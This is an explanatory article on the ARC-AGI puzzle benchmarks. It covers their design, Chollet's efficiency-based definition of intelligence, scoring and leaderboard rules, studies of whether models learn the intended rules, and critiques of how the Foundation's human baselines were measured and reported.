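# The ARC-AGI benchmarks: what they were designed to test, why AI systems keep solving them, and the dispute over harnesses

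## What the ARC-AGI tests look like and how they are run

ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle tests for AI systems. The name stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. Artificial general intelligence roughly means an AI that could learn to do anything a person can. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first test in 2019, and the second and third followed in March 2025 and March 2026. Each time, people with no training could solve the puzzles, but existing AI systems mostly failed. Newer systems were solving nearly all of the puzzles a few years later, or a few months later for the latest test. People disagree about why this keeps happening and what it shows, and in 2026 they also disagreed about how to run the third test.

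A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks cover school subjects, law or programming, where a system can do well by training on a lot of text. Chollet wanted problems on which such training would not help, because he sees intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, according to the summary of his 2019 paper in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*.

In April 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes under the name ARC Prize. Greg Kamradt is its president. The Foundation makes the tests, runs commercial models on them and holds yearly prize competitions. Some of its donations come from AI labs, which creates a conflict of interest because it also grades AI labs' models. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore denies donors access to hidden problems and any say over when results appear, and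 staff with a stake in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. Three outside academics review the methods, but not each result.

### One puzzle

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which the Foundation calls a task, is a small set of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. The solver gets two or more example pairs, usually about three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule turns it into. The solver then gets a test input alone and has two attempts to construct its output. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and a language model usually receives as digits.

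Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones, in which 0 stands for an empty cell:

```
Example 1        Example 2        Example 3
0 2 0   0 0 0    0 0 0   0 0 0    5 0 0   0 0 0
0 0 0 → 0 0 0    3 0 0 → 0 0 0    0 0 0 → 5 0 0
0 0 0   0 2 0    0 0 4   3 0 4    6 0 0   6 0 0

Test input
7 0 1 0
0 0 0 0
7 8 0 0
0 0 0 2
```

Several rules fit the first example. Perhaps the grid turns upside down, perhaps everything moves two rows down, or perhaps coloured cells drop to the floor. Example 2 rules out the first two: flipping the grid would put the 4 in the top row, and a shift of two rows would push both coloured cells off the bottom. That leaves falling, but with a gap in it, because nothing so far shows what happens when two coloured cells share a column. Example 3 fills the gap. The 5 comes to rest on top of the 6 and does not replace it. So the answer to the test is:

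```
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
7 0 0 0
7 8 1 2
```

None of the examples was four cells wide, and the solver has to choose the answer's height and width as well as fill in its cells. Only an exact match counts, according to the instructions in ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2*, so an answer with fifteen of sixteen cells right gets no credit.

A conventional machine-learning system could easily learn the falling rule from ten thousand examples, but this task provides only three, and the next task will have nothing to do with falling. Chollet and colleagues say that each task has its own logic and that people write them all by hand to keep them varied. The only prior knowledge a solver should need is what psychologists call core knowledge: basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children typically have before the age of four. ARC Prize counts 800 tasks in the first version.

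ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids and example pairs but makes the rules harder. Each task typically has two to five pairs, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A task may take several steps or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In a puzzle where objects fall, for example, the colour of a marker in one corner might decide which way they fall. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

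ARC-AGI-3 no longer uses example pairs. The solver plays small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions or a stated goal, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying actions. The score depends on how many actions the solver takes compared with the number people need.

### Models and the software around them

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A base model answers straight away. Developers train a reasoning model further, so that it writes out a long chain of thought before answering. In that chain it can try a rule such as "flip the grid" and backtrack when Example 2 contradicts it.

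Writing out this reasoning takes computation, which researchers call test-time compute. Somebody pays for it again with every problem, whereas a model's developer pays for the computation used in training only once. The amount varies widely, even on the same task. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's model Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one). Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at much greater length, used 138,000 tokens on the same task, about 1,400 times as many.

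Few people outside the companies that build the strongest models can run them on their own machines. Most users send text to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), get text back, and pay per token. Anyone who tests a commercial model therefore has to send the test questions to the company that built it.

A model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, including its own earlier writing. The limit hardly matters for grid puzzles, because a task with three example pairs and a test input, all at the maximum size, has 6,300 cells. But a single frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, so the full record after 300 moves has over 1.2 million. A program outside the model has to select which parts of that record to give the model.

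That program is part of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions. For the first two versions, the Foundation uses almost no harness. The model receives the task and returns a grid, and it cannot search the web or run code unless the Foundation declares otherwise. This setup cannot work for a game that lasts hundreds of turns. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the Foundation's original harness for the games as deliberately generic, whereas commercial developers fit harnesses to each model's features and quirks. The Foundation now reports results under two harnesses, called Standard and Provider Adapter.

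### Open and hidden problems

A puzzle tests memory if the model has been trained on it and its answer. Developers train language models on text from the web, so anything public may end up in the training data. The Foundation therefore sorts its puzzles into sets by who can see them.

Anyone can download the public set and practise on it. The semi-private set is hidden from the public, but the Foundation sends it to commercial models through their APIs, so the tasks pass through the servers of the companies being tested. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set, which is used for the offline competition. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation built 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games, and it intends the public games to demonstrate the format more than to provide practice.

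ARC Prize calls the set "semi-private" because its problems may leak over time. Its two main defences are contracts under which the companies retain no data from the tests, and a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores. A model that has trained on the public problems should do better on those than on hidden ones of equal difficulty. If the difference shrinks over the years, the hidden problems may have leaked too.

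That last check is less useful near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 98% on both sets shows no gap whether it reasoned or remembered. Interpreting the gap also requires knowing which set is harder, and the Foundation has published conflicting accounts of this for ARC-AGI-3. Its April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder.

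Keeping the test problems secret protects those problems, but it does little against a developer who trains a model on huge numbers of similar ones. The Foundation believes this has happened, on purpose or by accident, with the first two versions.

### Two routes to a score

The Foundation runs commercial models on the semi-private set itself and publishes their official scores on the verified leaderboard. It chooses which models to test, and usually requires that a company's API bring in more than $10 million a month. The rationale is that a company selling a general-purpose model is under pressure to make it good at more than these puzzles. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because high scores on the puzzles also bring publicity. Chollet and colleagues count four leading labs that reported ARC-AGI results in their models' public documentation in 2025.

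Scores come from a single run, not an average over several. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so each is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point, and a lead of one or two points on the leaderboard can mean that a system solved only a couple more puzzles in its one run.

The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but this cap evidently does not limit runs on the games. The semi-private runs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

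The other route is a yearly competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants submit a program that runs without internet access, which excludes GPT, Claude and every other model available only through an API. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the competition's limit as $50 of computation for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task. The verified leaderboard's $10,000 cap would allow about $83 a task.

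In the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize offered a grand prize of $700,000 for reaching 85% on the private set. The best entry scored 24%. Entrants had to publish their code to win any prize money. The 2026 rules kept this requirement and the ban on internet access, and added a separate track for the games.

The two kinds of score measure different things. A high place on the verified leaderboard shows that a company's model can solve the puzzles, at some cost and by methods the company need not disclose. Kaggle entries that score well are cheap to run, and anyone can inspect and rerun them, but their developers may have built them only for these puzzles.

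There is also a community leaderboard, which is open to almost any system, including harnesses. The Foundation does not verify entries by default. When it selects an exceptional entry to check, it compares the public and semi-private scores and accepts the result only if they are within 10 percentage points of each other on the first version, 3 on the second and 15 on the third.

### Scores in late 2026

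ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2, an OpenAI model of November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Ten models on the page have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, so that test no longer separates the best systems, a state known as saturation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard one. In the offline competition, whose results the Foundation released on December 4, the best entries scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

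## Intelligence defined as efficiency in learning new skills

A score of 98.5% shows that a system can solve the puzzles, but whether it also shows intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Chollet proposed a definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which also introduced the first ARC puzzles, and he designed the puzzles to fit that definition.

### The argument

Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but most can do nothing else. Their developers gave them knowledge of the game, millions of practice games, or both. Chollet thinks developers can produce skill this way at any task they know in advance. As ARC Prize puts it, they can "buy" skill for a system with unlimited training data or unlimited priors (what the system already knows when it starts the task).

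If developers can supply a system's skill themselves, skill alone does not show that the system is intelligent. A table listing the answer to every question on an exam would get full marks, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at a task but one needed far less knowledge and practice to get there, that system is more intelligent.

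A fair test then has to control for both priors and experience. Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after twenty practice games and the other after two million. The one that needed twenty may be the better learner, or its developer may have written a winning strategy into it beforehand, leaving it little to learn.

Chollet's argument is probably weakest where it moves from "skill is not enough" to "intelligence is efficiency". In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. When he asked the Turing Award winner Leslie Valiant for an opinion, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Efficient learning is worth measuring even if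 it is only part of intelligence, so Chollet's tests would still be useful, but a high score would then be evidence about that part only.

Other researchers define general intelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are already generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and finds support only under performance-based definitions, which exclude Chollet's. An employer may reasonably prefer a performance-based definition when deciding whether an AI can do the accounts. Chollet's definition is more useful for guessing how the AI will handle work it wasn't prepared for.

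### The definition in symbols

Chollet also gives a formal version, using algorithmic information theory. This theory measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Write $H(a)$ for that length, and $H(a \mid b)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when it gets $b$ for free. Simplified a little, the intelligence of a system is

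$$I = \operatorname{average\ over\ tasks}\left[\, w \cdot \theta \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of skill that the system reaches at a task, and $w$ is a weight for how much the task matters. The average runs over a chosen range of tasks, which for a comparison with people means tasks that people can learn. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that could lead to the skill.)

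$P$ stands for priors. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, and $S_0$ the system as its developer delivers it. Then

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid S_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

which is the share of the solution that the system has from the start. Take the invented puzzle with falling cells, and suppose that the shortest program for the falling rule is 200 bits long. If a developer has already supplied a routine for dropping objects, the system may have only 20 bits left to find, so $P$ is 180/200, or 0.9. A system that starts with no more than the notions of "object" and "down" may still lack 150 bits, which makes $P$ 0.25. Both systems may produce the right grid, but the one with the ready-made routine gets less credit for it.

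$E$ stands for experience, which is the useful information in the data that the system receives while it learns, again as a share of the whole solution. Information counts only if the system does not yet have it. If the system sees the same hint a hundred times without learning it, the hint counts a hundred times, so a slow learner has a large $E$ and a low $I$.

$GD$ is generalization difficulty, meaning how far the task goes beyond the training examples:

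$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol,\ S_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$TrainSol$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Suppose the falling puzzle had only Example 1. The shortest program that fits might be one that turns the grid upside down, which is little help in writing the falling rule, so $GD$ would be near 1 for a system with little built in. With all three examples, the shortest program that fits may well be the falling rule itself, and then $GD$ is near 0. The puzzle can still be hard, because $H$ measures how long a program is, and even a short program can take a very long time to find.

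### New to the system, and new to its developers

The formula for $GD$ includes $S_0$ because Chollet puts great weight on the difference between puzzles that are new to the system and puzzles that its developer did not anticipate either. Suppose a developer hears that many of the hidden puzzles involve falling objects and writes a routine for them. The puzzles are still new to the system, but the developer anticipated them and did part of the generalizing.

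Under Chollet's definition, a system earns credit only for handling situations that neither it nor its developer has met before, which he calls developer-aware generalization. Anything useful that the developer builds in raises the system's priors, $P$, and can lower the generalization difficulty, $GD$.

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, shows why the distinction matters. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the program searched by brute force through combinations of operations from a hand-written library. It had not seen the hidden puzzles, but its success depended on a person guessing well which operations the puzzles would need. ARC Prize makes a similar complaint about AI research on Atari video games, once a popular test. Its 2025 preview page for *ARC-AGI-3* lists among the faults of that research that developers built their own intelligence into the systems and that there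 was no truly hidden test set.

The distinction is harder to apply to a language model because nobody has read all of its training text. Its developers may have prepared it for a puzzle without knowing it. The formula would account for any knowledge the model gained this way, intended or not, but a tester who cannot inspect the training data cannot tell how much there is.

### From the definition to the puzzles

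Nobody can remove a person's prior knowledge, so a test that compares people with machines cannot start everyone from zero. Chollet instead picked knowledge that all people share and designed puzzles that require no other knowledge. He took his list of shared knowledge from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) describes four systems at the foundation of human knowledge, which represent objects, agents (things that act), numbers and geometry. The evidence comes from infants, adult non-human primates, and children and adults in different cultures. Kinzler and Spelke thought there might also be a fifth system.

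The list has since grown. Spelke, in *Precis of What Babies Know*, counts at least six systems: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The Foundation's list for its games includes basic physics such as gravity, momentum and bouncing, which is not a separate system on either of Spelke's lists. This probably does little harm, because the comparison needs knowledge that every human player has, whether they were born with it or learned it.

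Machines have no innate core knowledge. According to Chollet and colleagues, the public training puzzles are therefore meant to expose a solver to all the core knowledge that the hidden puzzles require.

The ban on language also controls priors, since a word or familiar symbol brings in knowledge that some solvers have and others lack. In the games, the ban covers letters, numerals, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A picture of a key would suggest a door to anyone who grew up with locks and to any model that has read about them.

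Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits the experience a test-taker can draw on. The Foundation uses a test resembling the formal theory to check that its games have separate rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. For two 1,000-line solutions, that means a joint program of 1,000 lines or fewer.

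The hidden test set is there for developer-aware generalization, since developers cannot write routines for puzzles they have not seen.

All of this controls what a puzzle requires, but not the solver's prior knowledge or training. If a lab trained a model on a million similar grids, the model would have high priors under Chollet's formula and earn little credit for good results. Its test score would still rise, because a percentage measures only $\theta$.

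### The formula cannot be computed

Nobody can use Chollet's formula to calculate a score for a person or a language model, because $H$ is uncomputable. No general procedure finds the shortest program for every output. One can always find some program that works, and its length is an upper bound on $H$, but a much shorter one may exist. Gurevich points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of $H$.

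He also shows that $GD$ depends on the programming language. Mathematicians usually ignore the choice of language because it changes $H$ by at most a constant, but $GD$ is a ratio, and adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. Suppose the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, so that $GD$ is 0.01. If every length were greater by a million in another language, perhaps because each program had to begin with a million symbols of boilerplate, the ratio would be 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. A task that hardly went beyond its training examples would then appear to go about as far beyond them as possible.

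One reply is that nobody would choose such a language, and that a sensible one with little built in would avoid the problem. Gurevich accepts this in principle. He also thinks that Chollet's approach does not really depend on the formalism, which can serve as inspiration without being taken literally. This seems right, because the puzzles follow from the verbal argument, and the formula is useful mainly as a reminder of what a tester has to hold fixed. But treating the formula this way means that the benchmark is a stand-in for the measure, and no one can compute the measure to check how good a stand-in it is.

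### Whether a correct grid shows that the solver learned the rule

In Chollet's theory, the skill a solver learns from a puzzle is the puzzle's rule. The test checks only the output grid, which a solver might get right without learning that rule. A group at the Santa Fe Institute investigated this possibility twice.

In the earlier study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three reasoning models for both the grid and the rule in words, then judged the rules by hand. When OpenAI's o3 got the grid right, its rule was wrong or unintended about 27% of the time. For people the figure was about 7%, although roughly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to judge.

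In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the number codes of the least common colours and took the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right grid, but the codes are arbitrary, so it would break if someone renumbered the colours.

These shortcuts may not count against the models, which received the colours as digits, so a pattern in the digits is a real pattern in their input. People saw colours, and nobody has checked whether they would take the same shortcuts with digits. But the shortcuts do affect what the benchmark measures, because the puzzles are supposed to require core knowledge, and a solver that sorts colour codes is using something else.

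*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could both solve a puzzle and use its rule in other ways. Five models were given the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, they also had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models got 63% to 89% of the ordinary answers right, but passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles written for the study, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

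These drops look worse than they are, because passing five tests in a row is harder than passing one and the models were inconsistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues retested it on 20 puzzles it had passed completely, comparing five different tests with a single kind of test repeated five times. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with the different tests and 20.2% with the repeated test, so most of those failures would have occurred without any new kinds of question.

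The study also found that models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave answers that contradicted it. But each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model could not look back at its program, as a person would. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning settings and are older than the leading models of late 2026. No one formally studied how people do on the five tests.

Ranking models by their ordinary scores is still a problem. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, 63.4%, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 72.9%. On the five extra tests, Kimi scored 38.6% and MiniMax scored 20.6%. If learning a rule means being able to use it in several ways, the ordinary score ranked these two in the wrong order.

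### People have an advantage in seeing the puzzles

After decades of looking at things, adults easily see a coloured grid as a handful of objects. A model given the same grid as text receives a string of digits, in which the cell directly below another may come thirty numbers later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, point out that people also find the puzzles far harder as lists of numbers. The models' low scores may therefore have come more from poor perception than from poor reasoning.

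Wang and colleagues tested this with models that take images as input. In one condition, a model saw the whole puzzle at once. In the other, it first described each image separately in words, so that it could not compare images at that stage, and then used the descriptions to help solve the puzzle. The second method worked much better. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair performed nearly as well as the strong model alone. Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to misperceived images.

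The extra step gives a model more computation as well as better descriptions, so perception may not explain the whole gain. The puzzles also came from three collections similar to ARC, and the official ARC tests usually give models text. But results on ConceptARC also suggest that perception matters. Without programming tools, o3 solved 77.1% of those puzzles as text and 5.6% as images, while people, who saw images, solved 73%. Given images and tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, so it sometimes stated the right rule and still failed the puzzle.

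In Chollet's terms, practised eyesight is a prior that the puzzles do not control for, and it favours people. This matters most for the old low scores, which may have made the models' reasoning look worse than it was. It does not cast doubt on the high scores of 2026, because a model that solves the puzzles from digits does so without that advantage. Models have other advantages, mainly the enormous amount of text they have learned from. People and models are supposed to have core knowledge in common, but both bring more than that to the puzzles.

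### A percentage leaves out efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, but the share of puzzles a system solves measures only skill. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose costs differed by a factor of more than a thousand, a difference that percentage scores don't show.

The Foundation has responded by publishing the cost per task next to the score. The best entry in the 2025 competition cost about $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that closing the remaining accuracy gap on the first two versions was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas.

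Cost efficiency, though, differs from the efficiency in the definition. $P$ and $E$ measure how much information the system had beforehand and how much it had to be shown. Price reflects computation, but it also depends on hardware and on what a company decides to charge, so it can halve in a year while the model stays the same. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other resources one could count, but leaves them out of the formula.

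The cost per task also leaves out training. A model that had practised on a billion grids and then answered each new one for a cent would look extremely efficient, though by the definition it would be a poor learner. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition by counting a player's actions, because each action in an unfamiliar game is a piece of experience. But the count starts when the game does, so it still leaves out whatever a model learned in training.

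## What "easy for humans" means in each version

All three tests compare machines with people, so it matters how well people do. The Foundation follows the design rule "easy for humans, hard for AI" and often says that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles.

"Easy for humans" could mean that every puzzle has been solved by at least one person, that the average person solves most of them, or that a single person can solve them all. Suppose ten people try the same ten puzzles, and each person solves only one, different from everyone else's. The group has solved 100% of the puzzles, but the average score is 10% and nobody has come near a full score. The Foundation's 100% figures show only that every puzzle was solved by someone in the group.

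### ARC-AGI-1

The official evidence for the first version comes from two people. Chollet and colleagues report that the two scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them. This sample is tiny and probably not typical. *ARC-AGI-2* attributes scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution", and lists the lack of reliable human data among the first version's faults. Later versions have no published scores for individuals who worked through a whole hidden set.

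LeGris, Vong and colleagues at New York University tested far more people in *H-ARC* (2024). They recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Most received five random tasks, either from the 400 public training tasks or from the 400 harder public evaluation tasks. They had three attempts at each task. They earned $10, plus $1 if they solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately.

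On average, people solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the same number AI systems get, the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%. About a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks quit early. The 64.2% average would have been 55.9% if they had failed every task they left unfinished, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. An earlier study, *Fast and flexible* (2021), found a higher average of 83.8%, but on only 40 training tasks.

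In the larger study, about ten people tried each of the 800 tasks, and 790 were solved by at least one person. LeGris and colleagues think this is a better measure of human competence than the averages, which also depend on pay, time pressure and who takes part. That seems right, but it still measures what people can solve collectively.

A third of the people given evaluation tasks solved every one they tried, but they had only about five each, so this is weak evidence about who could solve 400. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it gave 260 people the same 75 training tasks, with two hours and up to three attempts per task. Forty people from a university job board, who earned $30 and worked under supervision on a video call, averaged 89.5%. The other 220 worked online for $5 plus 10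 to 20 cents per solved task, and averaged 80.1%.

Individual scores in the online group ranged from 13.7% to 100%, even after Ahn and colleagues excluded 13 people who had solved ten puzzles or fewer. Scores count only the puzzles a person completed, and many people did not finish all 75, so a score of 100% may not cover the full set. As the session went on, people started drawing their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly.

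ARC-AGI-1 is easy for many individuals as well as for people collectively. The average person solves a clear majority of the tasks, and some people can solve nearly all of them, but a sizeable minority struggle.

### ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, the Foundation did its own testing. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people came to sessions in a conference room in San Diego. They earned $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. Their backgrounds varied widely, and neither occupation nor self-reported skill in maths, programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did.

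A task advanced if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one grid, but solving one was enough. The Foundation excluded tasks that didn't meet this rule as too hard. It could then say that people had solved 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but this would be true of any set chosen this way.

The rule also lets in some puzzles that most people cannot solve. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, a group of ten has about a 26% chance of containing at least two people who can. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem and points out that more than 300 candidate puzzles failed the rule, so very hard puzzles were not rare in the pool.

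The average is harder to pin down, because *ARC-AGI-2* gives several figures:

- 62% of all attempts at a test grid succeeded, including attempts at tasks that the Foundation later dropped.
- 66% succeeded on the tasks it kept.
- 75% succeeded when counted by task.

The kept tasks include a large training set, where the Foundation put tasks that most people found easy. But AI companies' official scores come from the 120 semi-private tasks. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart in the paper that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of these tasks solved it, an average success rate of 53% or lower. The Foundation's launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025), gives the average as 60%.

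The pay scheme may have lowered these averages. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting, and the Foundation counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. Task selection pushed the averages up, because the successes that qualified a task for inclusion also counted towards its success rate.

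The announcement's table misleadingly makes ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier than ARC-AGI-1, listing a "human panel" at 100% on the newer test and 98% on the older one. As the LessWrong post explains, the 98% was one person's score, while the 100% pools the successes of hundreds of people. The table also gives average scores of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1 and 60% for ARC-AGI-2, with a note that all scores allow two attempts. But the 64.2% is LeGris and colleagues' result for three attempts. Their figure for two is 60.2%, almost the same as the ARC-AGI-2 average. Even so, the averages are hardly comparable, because the ARC-AGI-1 scores come from online workers on a flat fee and the ARC-AGI-2 scores from visitors to a test centre with $5 at stake per puzzle.

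No published result shows that one person can solve all of ARC-AGI-2. Participants tried about 33 of the 1,848 test grids each. The paper states that "two independent human testers completed every task" in the evaluation sets. This probably means that every task had at least two solvers, not that two people worked through all 360, because the chart the paper refers to counts how many participants solved each task.

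The point at which machines caught up with humans depends on which human figure is used. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the semi-private tasks, which is about halfway to 100% but level with the average tester by the LessWrong estimate.

### Thirty seconds against three hundred

The Foundation's figures for how long people need per task don't match the studies well. It claims about 30 seconds for the first version and 5 minutes for the second. For the first version, LeGris and colleagues measured 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on evaluation tasks. For the second, *ARC-AGI-2* reports an average of 2.7 minutes.

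People spent much of that time clicking cells, so LeGris and colleagues also made a rough estimate of thinking time by adding up only the pauses of five seconds or more on solved tasks. This came to 66 seconds for training tasks and 97 seconds for evaluation tasks, still well above 30 seconds.

The studies used different interfaces and gave people different reasons to hurry, so they cannot establish the ratio. The second version has longer rules, so it may well take more thought, but these data do not support a factor of ten.

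### ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation ran its largest human study on the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco test centre. (Another Foundation account gives 458 participants.) Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Each person had one try at a game, but could restart the current level.

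The Foundation planned for ten people to try each game, and considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. When a game failed, its developers could watch recordings to see where people got stuck, then revise it and test it again. So the Foundation selected games that people could finish and also adjusted games until people could finish them.

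ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. Players finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished the hardest. The games spread out like this:

| Share of players who finished | Number of games |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | 4 |
| 25% to 49% | 11 |
| 50% to 74% | 9 |
| 100% | 1 |

Most players failed on 15 of the 25 games. ARC Prize says that at least two people beat every game and "typically five or more". That is accurate, since 16 of the public games had five or more finishers, but ten or more people had played each of them.

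Finishing a game requires beating every level, so a player who fails may have nearly won or may have hardly worked out what the game was about. In bp35, the game that only two of 14 people finished, the best ten players all cleared at least six of the nine levels. In ka59, half of the ten players cleared one level or none.

Many people also seem to have given up before they had to. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes out of the 20 allowed, so people might have finished more games with more patience. But the Foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games without much effort, as well as attempts of 30 actions or fewer, and both exclusions probably raised the completion rate.

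These results are less flattering to people than the Foundation's earlier impression. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported that "most humans beat the games" after more than 1,200 people had played three of them online. Those players had chosen to take part, and some might have practised without logging in, so the Foundation didn't use their results for scoring. In the controlled tests, players finished the same three games in 16 of 33 plays. (The games may have changed in between.)

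The slogan still misleads readers. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* said that humans "reliably score >90%" on the games. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester got 48% on the official score, which gives credit for unfinished games. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 had roughly guessed 40% to 80% from the Foundation's graphs, and objected that the human baseline of 100% counts only people who succeeded.

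The data also don't show that any one person could finish all the games, since people played about nine in a session and the full benchmark has 135. For ARC-AGI-3, the data support only the collective claim. The average person finished fewer than half of the public games they tried, and would finish an even smaller share of the hidden games if those are harder, as the Foundation's paper says.

### Choosing puzzles by who can solve them

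Comparing a pooled human score of 100% with one model's score means comparing a group with an individual. Pooling raises machine scores too. In the 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2* reports that all the entries together solved 49%. It would be fairer to compare that 49% with the 100% that the two human testers solved together, and the 20% with one person's score.

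The choice of puzzles can also skew the comparison. Suppose a person and a program each solve half of 1,000 puzzles, and whether one solves a puzzle has nothing to do with whether the other does. The person will then have solved about 250 puzzles that the program did not. A test made of only those puzzles would give the person 100% and the program 0%, although they did equally well on the full 1,000. Choosing the roughly 250 puzzles that only the program solved would reverse the result.

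The Foundation's selection is milder than this, but it also favors humans over machines. The Foundation required that humans had solved the tasks, and it removed from the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets every task that a program had solved in the 2020 contest. It also designed new tasks around weaknesses it found in reasoning models. For the games, it accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

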